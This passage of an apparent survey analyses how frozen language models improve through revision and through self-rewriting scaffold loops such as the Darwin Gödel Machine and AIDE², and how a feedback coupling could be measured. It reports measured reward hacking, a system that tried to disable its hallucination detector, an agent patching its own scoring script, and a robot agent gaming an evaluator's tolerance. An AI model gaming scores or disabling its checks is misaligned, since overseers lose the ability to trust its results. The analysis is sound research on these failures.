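Forcing a model to keep thinking can lower accuracy much more. In one experiment in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), prompts to continue raised the average length from 1,100 tokens to 15,980, and accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.3%. On factual questions, thinking longer may have no effect. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. That makes sense if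 the model never learned the fact, since it would have to look it up.

The number of useful rounds varies a lot between models. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), revision added 1.3 to 6 points on AIME 2025 for three small models, and the gains levelled off by the second or third round. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) allowed up to 12 rounds of reasoning and measured accuracy after each. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved clearly with more rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually finished in fewer.

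Training seems to account for some of this difference. *InftyThink+* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning in rounds. Its accuracy soon plateaued before training but kept improving into later rounds afterwards, although the first few rounds still brought the largest gains. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to check its own proofs. Its proofs of olympiad problems improved as the maximum number of attempts rose from one to eight, and the proofs it rated highest were better than its average. So language models don't always have the failures that Huang and colleagues found in 2023, even though their weights stay fixed while they revise.

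The strongest results combine revision with a separate checking step. The pipeline in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad using existing public models. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a later system called Aletheia uses separate agents to generate, verify and revise solutions, and extends the approach to research-level mathematics.

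### Revising one answer or sampling several

Instead of revising one answer, a system could use the same computation to generate several independent answers. In *parallel sampling*, the model answers the question several times without seeing its earlier attempts. The system then takes the most common answer, or an evaluator selects one. In *sequential revision*, the model uses each attempt as input for the next.

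A fair comparison between revision and majority voting gives both the same amount of computation. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a draft, critique and revision take as much computation as three answers. A majority vote over three independent answers would be right 64.8% of the time. If revision raises accuracy from 60% to 64%, it improves the answer, but by less than voting would have with the same computation.

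Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* that parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling on AIME 2025 and on 167 programming problems. Applying the same vote to a sequence of revisions didn't close the gap, so voting wasn't the main reason. The longer context in sequential sampling wasn't the main reason either, because adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 63%.

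The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. When a model could see a previous solution, it produced shorter reasoning and tended to write a similar solution. In one sequence, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth attempts used almost the same argument to reach 147, when the right answer was 735. But Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, not the number of tokens, so the shorter reasoning also meant that the sequential method used less computation.

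Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, did match token budgets and got the opposite result, with sequential revision ahead in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six parallel attempts. But each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, so some of the advantage may come from sequential revision being able to continue a longer solution in the next step, when a parallel attempt would be cut off.

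The result from Bilal and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. Their method and ordinary voting both began with eight solutions, but their method then put each solution through four rounds of three steps, so it called the model 104 times while voting called it eight times. They do have evidence that a larger vote would bring limited benefit. On AIME 2024, going from two samples to 32 increased the number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5.

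The better method probably depends on the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long tasks where each step depends on the previous one. Voting over short answers was far less accurate than step-by-step thinking with the same number of tokens, because no number of independent short attempts can replace a long calculation. When a model has room to finish but has started with a bad idea, a fresh attempt is more useful than reviewing the old one.

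Parallel sampling works much better with a reliable evaluator. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one right answer. A program that can check answers would find it, but a vote among the attempts would usually miss it.

### Many rounds of improvement without compounding

In the correction model, the quality of the first draft doesn't affect the accuracy the model eventually reaches. In the table, one set of answers starts 40 points ahead of the other, but its lead shrinks to 9.5 points after five rounds. Base capability still matters, but only through *c* and *s*, which determine how well the model revises.

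The gains in the first column are 7.5 points, then 5.6, then 4.2, each about three-quarters of the one before. If this pattern continues, the total gain approaches 7.5/(1 − 0.75) = 30 points, the same sum as for a linear amplifier that feeds back 0.75 of its output. In Yudkowsky's terms, the process is weakly self-improving, because the answers get better while the model's ability to correct them stays the same.

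This conclusion holds even when accuracy improves for many rounds. With *c* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.0125, accuracy still tends to 80%, but it takes about 11 rounds to cover half the distance from its starting value to that limit. Someone who saw steady progress over a dozen rounds might think the improvement was compounding, even though each gain was slightly smaller than the last.

For the loop to compound, earlier rounds would have to make the model better at later ones, by raising *c* or lowering *s*. This could happen if the model proved a lemma that exposed errors elsewhere in its argument, or wrote a good test for its own program. But the model tends to correct the easiest errors first, so later rounds tend to correct a smaller share of what remains. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, and in any round it has a 40% chance of correcting each of 50 of them and no chance of correcting the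 rest. Ignoring spoiled answers, it corrects on average 20% of its errors in the first round, 15% of what remains in the second and about 11% in the third. Accuracy also can't rise above 100%, which is one reason it is hard to infer the feedback coupling from the number of useful rounds.

A better base model's remaining errors may be harder for it to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the correction rate after three rounds was 68% for GPT-3.5 and 20% for a stronger DeepSeek model. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper's proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as setting up the problem wrongly. But when Tao and colleagues told five models which answers were wrong, DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of the five, also corrected the largest share.

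Even if the explanation is right, a stronger model can gain less from each round and still end up more accurate. If *c* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and *s* falls from 0.05 to 0.01, accuracy approaches 91% over repeated rounds instead of 80%.

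## A frozen model rewriting the software around it

A frozen model can revise its scaffold as well as its answers. Changes to the scaffold remain after the session ends, so they may also help the model make the next change.

Most systems that do this run some version of the same loop:

1. Start an archive with one working agent, made up of a frozen model and a scaffold.
2. Choose an agent from the archive to modify.
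3. Have an agent propose a change to the chosen agent's code and write it.
4. Run the modified agent on a set of tasks and score it.
5. Keep it or discard it, and return to step 2.

The agent can usually change its prompts, tools, memory and the order in which it works. People set the evaluator, the budget and the rules for choosing which agents to modify and keep, and they leave the model's weights frozen. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a small case in which an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 of compute editing the scaffold around the model Kimi K3. After the edits, the system solved 79 of 89 command-line tasks, up from 69. Schmid argues that for now the agent must not be able to edit the evaluator, because it could change the test so that broken code passed.

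### Testing changes instead of proving them

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that could rewrite any of its own code. It would make a change only after proving that the change increased its expected utility, meaning its expected performance on a goal set in advance. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible way to build anything like it until powerful language-model agents became available, and the systems that followed dropped the proof requirement.

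*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries each change and checks the score, because nobody can work out from a tool's code whether it will help the agent. A testing tool that helps an agent in one setup might confuse it in another, depending on how the model reacts.

This gives up the Gödel machine's guarantee. A proof would rule out harmful changes, provided the goal and the assumptions were right. Test scores depend partly on luck, so choosing the highest of many scores favours lucky agents. Suppose 40 equally good agents each have a 40% chance of solving any task. If each attempts 60 tasks, the best score will be about 54% on average, so a loop that treated it as the agent's true success rate would record a false improvement of about 14 points.

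In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), one of the first systems to try this with a language model. Its improver is a program that calls a model to write better versions of other programs and of the improver itself. STOP scores each new improver by the quality of the solutions it produces. This is close to measuring whether the improver got better at improving programs, but Zhang and colleagues object that the tasks behind such a score may not need the same skills as self-improvement.

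### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) addresses that objection by using agents whose tasks are programming problems. Modifying an agent is also a programming problem, so an agent that gets better at its tasks should also get better at modifying itself.

The initial agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, a command line and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. In each round, OpenAI's o1 read the log of a task that the chosen agent had failed and suggested one general improvement, which the agent then wrote into its own code. The new agent attempted 10 tasks, then 50 more if it still worked. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the strongest agents then attempted 200.

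Every agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The chance of choosing an agent for modification was proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves only a fifth but has no offspring gets 0.047, almost the same. The rule keeps weak agents in play because one of them may contain a change that becomes useful later.

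After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. It could view a range of lines in a file and replace a single piece of text. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the archive and always modified the latest working version, the score reached only 23.0%, because one bad edit made every later one harder. Always modifying the best agent gave 39.7%.

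On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full set. Some of its apparent gain was therefore luck or specific to those 50 tasks. Its score on the full set was still far above the initial agent's 14.2%.

The improvements found on SWE-bench carried over well to another model and another benchmark. The same scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench, and the scaffold scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that had evolved there. The improvements found on Polyglot added only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and on Polyglot itself they raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these last results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but gains of about one point are weak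 evidence. The search had used o3-mini to solve the Polyglot tasks, so it may have mostly fixed problems that Claude didn't have.

### Rewriting an agent that does AI research

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, applies the loop to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score, such as the accuracy of a small model it is training, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version only if it beats the best so far.

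The research agent sees a public score as it works, but whether its new code is kept depends on a private score on hidden data. Every version has the same budget, so a gain has to come from spending the money better.

Gemini 3 Flash ran the research agents and Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer loop. The outer loop started from a stripped-down version of Weco's original research agent. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

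Srikanth and colleagues then ran the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Production agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
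| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Both later agents beat the starting agent on every test, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The final agent was level with the production agent on FML-Bench, and its lead on MLE-Bench was about the size of the statistical error. Its lead on ALE-Bench was large, but even the starting agent did slightly better than the production agent there. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. The final agent found a good solution in all three, and the production agent in at most one.

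A good engineer would recognise many of the improvements. The starting agent pasted its whole history into every prompt, while the final agent used a short summary, which made its prompts about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, whereas the final agent alternated between five strategies and, every five steps, continued the best solution under a different strategy. The final agent also had a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed the rule, they found it had never changed a choice.

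The new scaffold also helped other models, though not always. With $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench in the final scaffold, while the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting scaffold. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5. At this larger budget, 48 of the starting agent's ALE-Bench runs ended early because their prompts exceeded the model's context window, so part of the ALE-Bench gain may come from fixing that one flaw.

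Weco announced AIDE² in July 2026 as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's account of the announcement. The claim is hard to defend, and the September paper doesn't repeat it. A year earlier, improved agents in the DGM had already carried out later rounds of modification. In AIDE²'s eight-day run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting and stayed the same while the research agent improved. AIDE²'s main contribution is the quality of its tests, which compare an evolved agent with a serious human-built one on AI research tasks that the loop never used.

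### Better scores without better results

An agent is *reward hacking* when it raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Private scores catch a lot of this. Of the AIDE² rewrites that were graded and rejected, about a quarter had beaten the best agent so far on the public score. A loop with only public scores would have accepted them as improvements.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures reward hacking across thousands of runs with three leading models. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics chips, 73.8% of optimizations raised the visible score with no gain on the hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench the figure was 46.8%. These figures probably include ordinary overfitting as well as cheating. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, which is a bad sign for any loop that has to run for a long time.

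In AIDE², by contrast, reward hacking fell. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on KernelBench, which AIDE² never used for selection, and compared the speedup of their code on its own with its speedup inside a real training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the code crashed or kept less than half of its speedup. Among only 38 cases, the count fell from about 21 (55%) for the starting agent to 12 (32%) for the final one, while the production agent had 15 (39%). Selecting on private scores may have favoured agents whose gains were real, but the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible.

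The final agent also patched a faulty scoring script, which had been failing every test case in one task whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as the agent repairing a fault it could have exploited. The patch was a repair, but it also shows that the agent's code could affect how its own work was scored, which is the kind of access Schmid warns about.

In a worse case, when Zhang and colleagues tried using the DGM to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up, the system tried to disable the hallucination detector instead. In the main experiments, o1 had access to the private tests when it suggested improvements, but the researchers checked the logs and code by hand and found no sign that any agent had memorised the answers.

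### Evaluators that change along with the agents

An evaluator can stop being useful even if nobody games it. As the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* points out, once an agent has learned everything a test can detect, higher ability no longer raises its score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the system improve its evaluators too.

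When the system learns to write scientific papers, for example, an AI reviewer scores them. Meanwhile, the system develops other reviewers and compares their verdicts with known decisions to accept or reject papers. At certain checkpoints, a new reviewer replaces the current one if it does better on these known cases. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer, because mixing them with new ones would make some agents look better or worse just because different reviewers scored them. People still choose the known cases and the rules for replacing a reviewer, so there is still a limit on how far the system can improve, though it is higher than with a fixed reviewer.

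In programming, where tests already check the code, the system added an AI code reviewer as a second source of feedback. Iacob and colleagues ran the search with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and then tested the resulting scaffolds at three levels of effort on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks:

| Scaffold | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
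| Evolved with a fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Evolved with a changing evaluator | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The changing evaluator led to a better scaffold, but that scaffold's advantage over the standard one shrinks from 13.3 points at low effort to 2.7 at high effort. The scaffold from the fixed-evaluator search gives no advantage at high effort. Thinking longer apparently lets a model do some of what a better scaffold does.

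For paper writing, the average acceptance rate across four AI reviewers rose from 21.8% with a fixed evaluator to 38.8% with a changing one, at about the same search cost. Excluding the system's own reviewer, which was one of the four, the averages are 25.7% and 42.0%, so the gain doesn't depend on that reviewer. But no human judged the papers, and the AI reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 2% of the improved writer's papers and another accepting 81%.

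The fixed-evaluator reviewer also accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this bias, the system collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them, whether or not the papers were good. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions.

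The results for olympiad proofs were weaker. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for the human-designed pipeline that had reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed pipeline averaged 4.08.

### Whether the improver got better at improving

A simple test is to run the loop again with the initial agent making every change. The scaffold can still accumulate improvements, but the improver can't benefit from them. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the DGM, and Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) ran it on SelfSearch, a system that uses no benchmark during its search. Each SelfSearch agent reads records of earlier attempts at self-modification and changes its own code, and the new version then does the same in the next round. Ten generations with DeepSeek models cost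 $4.03 and produced a scaffold that solved 73 of 89 command-line tasks, equal to the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison.

| System and test | Initial agent | Improver fixed | Improver changing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGM, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| DGM, Polyglot subset | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| SelfSearch with GPT, SWE-bench | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| SelfSearch with DeepSeek, SWE-bench | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

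In the DGM, a fixed improver was enough for about 60% of the gain, and the rest is consistent with the improver getting better. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its advantage over the fixed improver probably isn't luck. In SelfSearch, the advantage was only two tasks out of 120 with GPT and 3.5 with DeepSeek, which could easily be chance.

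The DGM also shows a more direct sign of better self-modification. When the improver could change, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when it was fixed. But the share was also 32.5% with a changing improver and no archive, so changing the improver wasn't enough by itself. And because o1 chose what to improve in every round, the system could get better at carrying out changes but not at choosing them.

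An agent's own success rate may also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, according to Iacob and colleagues. Their search therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a rule taken from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the DGM. An agent that solves 40% of tasks could take priority over one that solves 50% if the first agent's descendants did better.

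Srikanth and colleagues tested the improver in AIDE² with what they call an ignition test. They put the evolved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The evolved agent reached that level in about 20 steps and the production agent in about 40. This difference would be important if it were real, but the runs varied too much to tell, and more runs would have been too expensive.

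The most encouraging evidence comes from *Hyperagents* (2026), whose system can also rewrite the code that makes the changes. Agents that had already improved themselves in other fields progressed faster at grading olympiad mathematics than the initial agent did, and finished higher, reaching 0.640 after 200 rounds (confidence interval 0.550 to 0.720). They may have brought better general-purpose code as well as better ways of improving, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a better improver. By contrast, *RSI-Env* (2026), which also lets agents train their models, reports that stronger outside improvers don't consistently produce better results. If the feedback coupling were strong, a better improver should usually have helped. Separating these effects would take many repeated runs in which only the improver differs.

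### Where the gains run out

AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which Srikanth and colleagues call a sustained trend. Random scores also keep setting records, though. If 100 scores come from the same distribution, the chance that the *n*th is the highest so far is 1/n, and the expected number of new records after the first score is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Weco did three such runs, which accepted seven, two and four rewrites, so the number of accepted rewrites is poor evidence that a loop is working. The held-out benchmarks are much better evidence, and they indicate that the gains were real but came mostly early. On three of the four benchmarks, the agent from step 47 had already improved nearly as much as the agent from step 85, or more. On ALE-Bench, it had 70% of the later agent's improvement. The ignition runs also finished, on average, almost exactly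 where the original run did, which suggests a ceiling near 0.78 for that model, budget and set of tasks.

Other systems slow down at different points. The DGM with a fixed improver made most of its progress in the early rounds, and nobody knows how the full system would have performed after round 80. The Red Queen system kept improving on DeepSWE after the fixed-evaluator search had stalled. In paper writing, though, a search that used five times as many tokens raised its acceptance rate only from 38.8% to 40.5%.

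Some plateaus end when the agent changes its search method. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that went 35 attempts without a new record on a geometry problem until it changed how much computing time each follow-up attempt received. On another problem, it was stuck for 41 attempts until it began including the code of other strong solutions in its instructions. Without a comparison run, we can't be certain that these changes ended the plateaus, but they are examples of an agent changing its own method of improvement.

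How long a system keeps improving also depends on its model. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), frozen models played repeated rounds of chess, Go and Hex and could save notes and tools between rounds. Some kept getting better at games they hadn't practised on, while others stayed close to their initial level. The models that improved least often failed to reuse what they had saved. Two agents that start at a similar level can end up at very different ones, so starting ability doesn't reliably predict how much an agent will improve.

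In May 2026, reports circulated that agents gain little after their first change to a scaffold. They seem to trace back not to a research paper but to a Reddit post about more than 1,000 scaffold experiments, which the news aggregator PulseAugur cites as its source. The poster, who says it isn't meant as a benchmark claim, writes that an agent can make one meaningful change, and that further improvement depends mostly on building a system that can tell which changes are safe to build on.

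There is better evidence for a similar pattern in robotics. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and repair programs for controlling a simulated robot. Seven programs passed the final test, and five of them came from a first draft that already met the targets. Where repair was needed, revising the previous version worked better than starting again in all eight comparisons. Against the best of several new drafts, revision did better in only five of eight, so much of its apparent advantage could come from having more tries.

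Large early gains are also easier to get when the starting scaffold is poor. SelfSearch began with a version of the DGM's initial agent, and within three generations both of its lines of agents had added text replacement and viewing by line range, the same tools the DGM had found. Any competent programmer would add these tools, and the gain from adding them can't be repeated. In a harder test in *Hyperagents*, the search built on a mathematics grader that people had already refined, and after 200 rounds the grader's score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700.

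## Why the strength of feedback is hard to measure in a frozen system

The feedback coupling, *r*, measures how much the rate of improvement changes when the system doing the improving becomes more capable. Measuring it requires comparing improvers of different capability. A frozen model revising its own answers doesn't allow that comparison, because its weights are the same in every round. Its scores over ten rounds show how its gains depend on the text it has already written and the compute it has spent, but not what a better improver would have done with the same text.

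The power law dA/dt = kA^r hides this problem because *A* represents both the level of the thing being improved, which determines how many easy gains are left, and the ability of the improver. When a model revises a draft, only the draft improves. In the earlier example of self-correction, accuracy rose from 50% to 57.5% and then to 63.1%. Fitting the power law to those two gains gives an *r* of about −2, although the model's skill at revising never changed. The −2 reflects only how quickly the number of wrong answers left to correct shrank.

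### When the scaffold changes too

When a model rewrites its own scaffold, it changes both the agent making the improvements and the code that agent starts from. If the agent in round 20 makes smaller gains than the agent in round 1, it may be worse at improving the scaffold, or there may be less left to fix because the code is already better.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove that ordinary runs can't separate these explanations if each state of the system always comes with the same improver. Let g(s, I) be the expected gain when improver *I* works on state *s* with a fixed budget. A run measures *g* only for the pairs it visits. A world in which all improvers are equally good, and the gain depends on the state alone, would produce exactly the same data if its gains matched the observed ones at every visited pair. Further runs of the same kind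 measure those pairs more precisely, but they don't measure what a different improver would have achieved.

The assumption is strict, since two runs might reach the same state with different improvers, which would allow a comparison. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own saved edits nearly meets it.

Comparing improvers at equal scores doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, two systems both score zero, but any improver can gain 0.1 from the first and 0.8 from the second. Someone who saw the old improver work on the first system and the new one on the second would wrongly conclude that the new improver is better by 0.7.

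The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50% on SWE-bench with a changing improver and 39% with a fixed one. This experiment tests whether letting the improver change is useful over a whole run. It doesn't show that a later agent would make better changes than an earlier one to the same code, because the improvers in the two runs were soon modifying different agents.

### Reading feedback from a depth curve

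There is a tempting way to get *r* from a frozen model without comparing improvers. Let *Q* be the quality of an answer and *n* the depth of reasoning, such as the number of revisions. Suppose quality follows the power law, with *a* as a constant:

dQ/dn = aQ^r

The solution is the same as before, with depth in place of time. For *r* below 1, it is a linear function of *n* raised to the power 1/(1 − r). Once *n* is large, the starting quality Q₀ hardly matters, and *Q* grows roughly as n^α, where

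α = 1/(1 − r)

Plotting log *Q* against log *n* then gives a line of slope *α*, and *r* = 1 − 1/*α*. A slope of 2 would mean *r* is 0.5.

The algebra is right but applies only at large depths. If *r* is 0.5 and both Q₀ and *a* are 1, the slope is 1 at a depth of 2 and 1.67 at a depth of 10. A researcher who measured the slope at a depth of 2 would conclude that *r* was zero.

A more serious problem is that a slope of 2 can occur without any feedback into the improver. Suppose a model proves one new lemma per round without getting better at it, and *Q* counts the pairs of lemmas it could combine. After *n* rounds there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so *Q* grows roughly as n². The formula gives *r* = 0.5, but only because the researcher chose to count pairs rather than lemmas.

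Eastwood (2026) proposes a law called the ARC Principle, which uses the relation between α and the strength of feedback, and applies it to AI, quantum computing, physics and neuroscience. For AI, Eastwood reports α = 2.24, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.0, based on 12 competition maths problems given to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. That would put *r* at about 0.55, with a range from 0.33 to 0.67. Sequential reasoning solved 11 of the 12 problems (91.7%) using 412 tokens, while parallel attempts solved 8 (66.7%) using 1,101. Even if sequential reasoning won on three problems and lost on none, three such results would all favour the same method a quarter of the time by chance alone.

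Another problem with the exponent is that accuracy can't exceed 100%. An α of 2.24 multiplies quality by 4.7 with each doubling of depth, so a model that started above 21% would reach 100% within one doubling. Converting accuracy into an uncapped measure would avoid this but would also change α. Tokens are a poor measure of depth because a model can use them on repetition or on a harder problem. With so few maths problems, a curve that levelled off would probably fit as well as a power law. These flaws would matter little if the experiment had varied the improver, but R1's weights were the same throughout. Eastwood treats an α above 1 as an important threshold, and infers that alignment built into a model's reasoning would scale with capability while external constraints would not. But in the equation, α is above 1 for any *r* between 0 and 1, where percentage growth is slowing down. Accuracy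 on maths problems is also no evidence about alignment.

### Running two improvers from the same start

Scaffold loops allow a better experiment because researchers can save every version of the agent and reuse it. They give an early version and a late version separate copies of the same starting scaffold, let each spend the same budget improving its copy, and test the results on tasks that neither version has seen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test, and AIDE²'s "ignition test" has the same design.

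Suppose the old agent solves 40% of a set of tasks and the new one solves 50%, so capability has risen by 25%. Each improves a copy of the original scaffold, which scores 40%. The old agent's copy ends at 46.0% and the new agent's at 46.6%. The gains are 6.0 and 6.6 points, a rise of 10%, so

r = ln(1.10)/ln(1.25) ≈ 0.43

This value assumes that a better starting scaffold makes the next gain neither easier nor harder. To check that, the researchers would also have both agents improve the 50% scaffold. The four gains, in points, might be:

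| Starting scaffold | Old agent's gain | New agent's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.95 |

An ordinary run would contain only the 6.0 and the 4.95, which give an *r* of −0.86, so the loop would seem to be failing. The full table separates that figure into +0.43 from the better improver and −1.29 from the harder starting point. The two effects add, like the routes by which efficiency affects its own growth in the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Acceleration depends on the total, but only the +0.43 shows whether the agent got better at improving.

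*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of work. It says a round has positive recursive gain if a system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the new improver's gain should be positive as well as larger than the old one's, because otherwise an agent could pass by doing less damage than its predecessor.

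### What the controls have to remove

Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose each agent picks its best scaffold by its score on 200 tasks. If the true success rate is 40%, luck typically moves a score by about 3.5 points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that choosing the best of 100 equally good candidates with independent errors inflates the score by 2.51 times that amount, or 8.7 points here. Choosing the best of 26 would inflate it by about 6.9 points. So if the new agent works faster and tries 99 changes plus the original scaffold, while the old one tries 25 plus the original, the new agent appears to win by 1.8 points even if every change was useless. That is three times the 0.6-point difference in the example. Errors on shared tasks tend to be correlated, which would reduce the inflation, but there's no reason for it to cancel out between the agents.

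Testing the chosen scaffolds on held-out tasks removes this inflation, which often appears in real systems. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the DGM, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 programming tasks that guided its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. In another system, Athanor, the selected candidate's first score was higher than the average of its later scores in 19 of 23 cases.

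Held-out tasks don't help if the evaluator is wrong about what counts as success. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop whose changes had to pass repeated trials and a held-out task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never succeeded at the target task. One evaluator accepted any position within a sphere, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

A sham-feedback control runs the same loop with shuffled scores or with error logs from unrelated tasks, to measure how much of the apparent gain occurs without useful feedback. If a sham run showed that 4 points of each gain in the example were inflation, the real gains would be 2.0 and 2.6. The second would be 30% larger than the first, and *r* would be about 1.2 instead of 0.43. An error that affects both improvers equally can therefore put *r* on the wrong side of the threshold.

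A best-of-n control uses the whole budget on independent rewrites of the starting scaffold and keeps the best one. If this does as well as a chain of improvements, building each improvement on the last has added nothing. The budget needs to cover both tokens and testing, since two agents can make the same number of proposals while using very different amounts of each.

Besides a better method, the new agent may also bring a memory that contains notes about the tasks, or pieces of code that solve them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng exclude a comparison from a system called SwarmRSI because the research state it inherited included parts of solutions. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a frozen-knowledge control, which keeps the improver but withholds what it learned from earlier repairs. If the advantage disappears, it came from that knowledge. This might still be a valuable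 improvement, but it would probably help less on unfamiliar problems.

### How many tasks and runs it takes

A difference between 46.0% and 46.6% is very hard to detect. If researchers test each scaffold on a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(0.460 × 0.540/200 + 0.466 × 0.534/200) ≈ 0.050

The standard error of the difference between the scaffolds' scores is 5 points, about eight times the difference being looked for. Reducing it to 0.3 points would take about 55,000 tasks per scaffold. Even then, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 0 to 1.2 points, which is consistent with any *r* from 0 to 0.8. Just distinguishing *r* = 0 from *r* = 1 would take about 9,000 tasks per scaffold, because the expected end scores differ by only 1.5 points.

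Pairing helps. If both scaffolds attempt the same tasks, the ones that both solve or both fail cancel out, and only the disagreements add noise. Suppose the scaffolds disagree on 10% of tasks. The standard error with 200 tasks falls to

√(0.10/200) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points, and reaching 0.3 takes about 11,000 tasks instead of 55,000. The saving depends on how similar the scaffolds are. If success with one were unrelated to success with the other, they would disagree on about half the tasks, and pairing would save nothing. The same model run twice with the same scaffold may also give different answers, so some disagreement remains unless the researchers average several attempts at each task.

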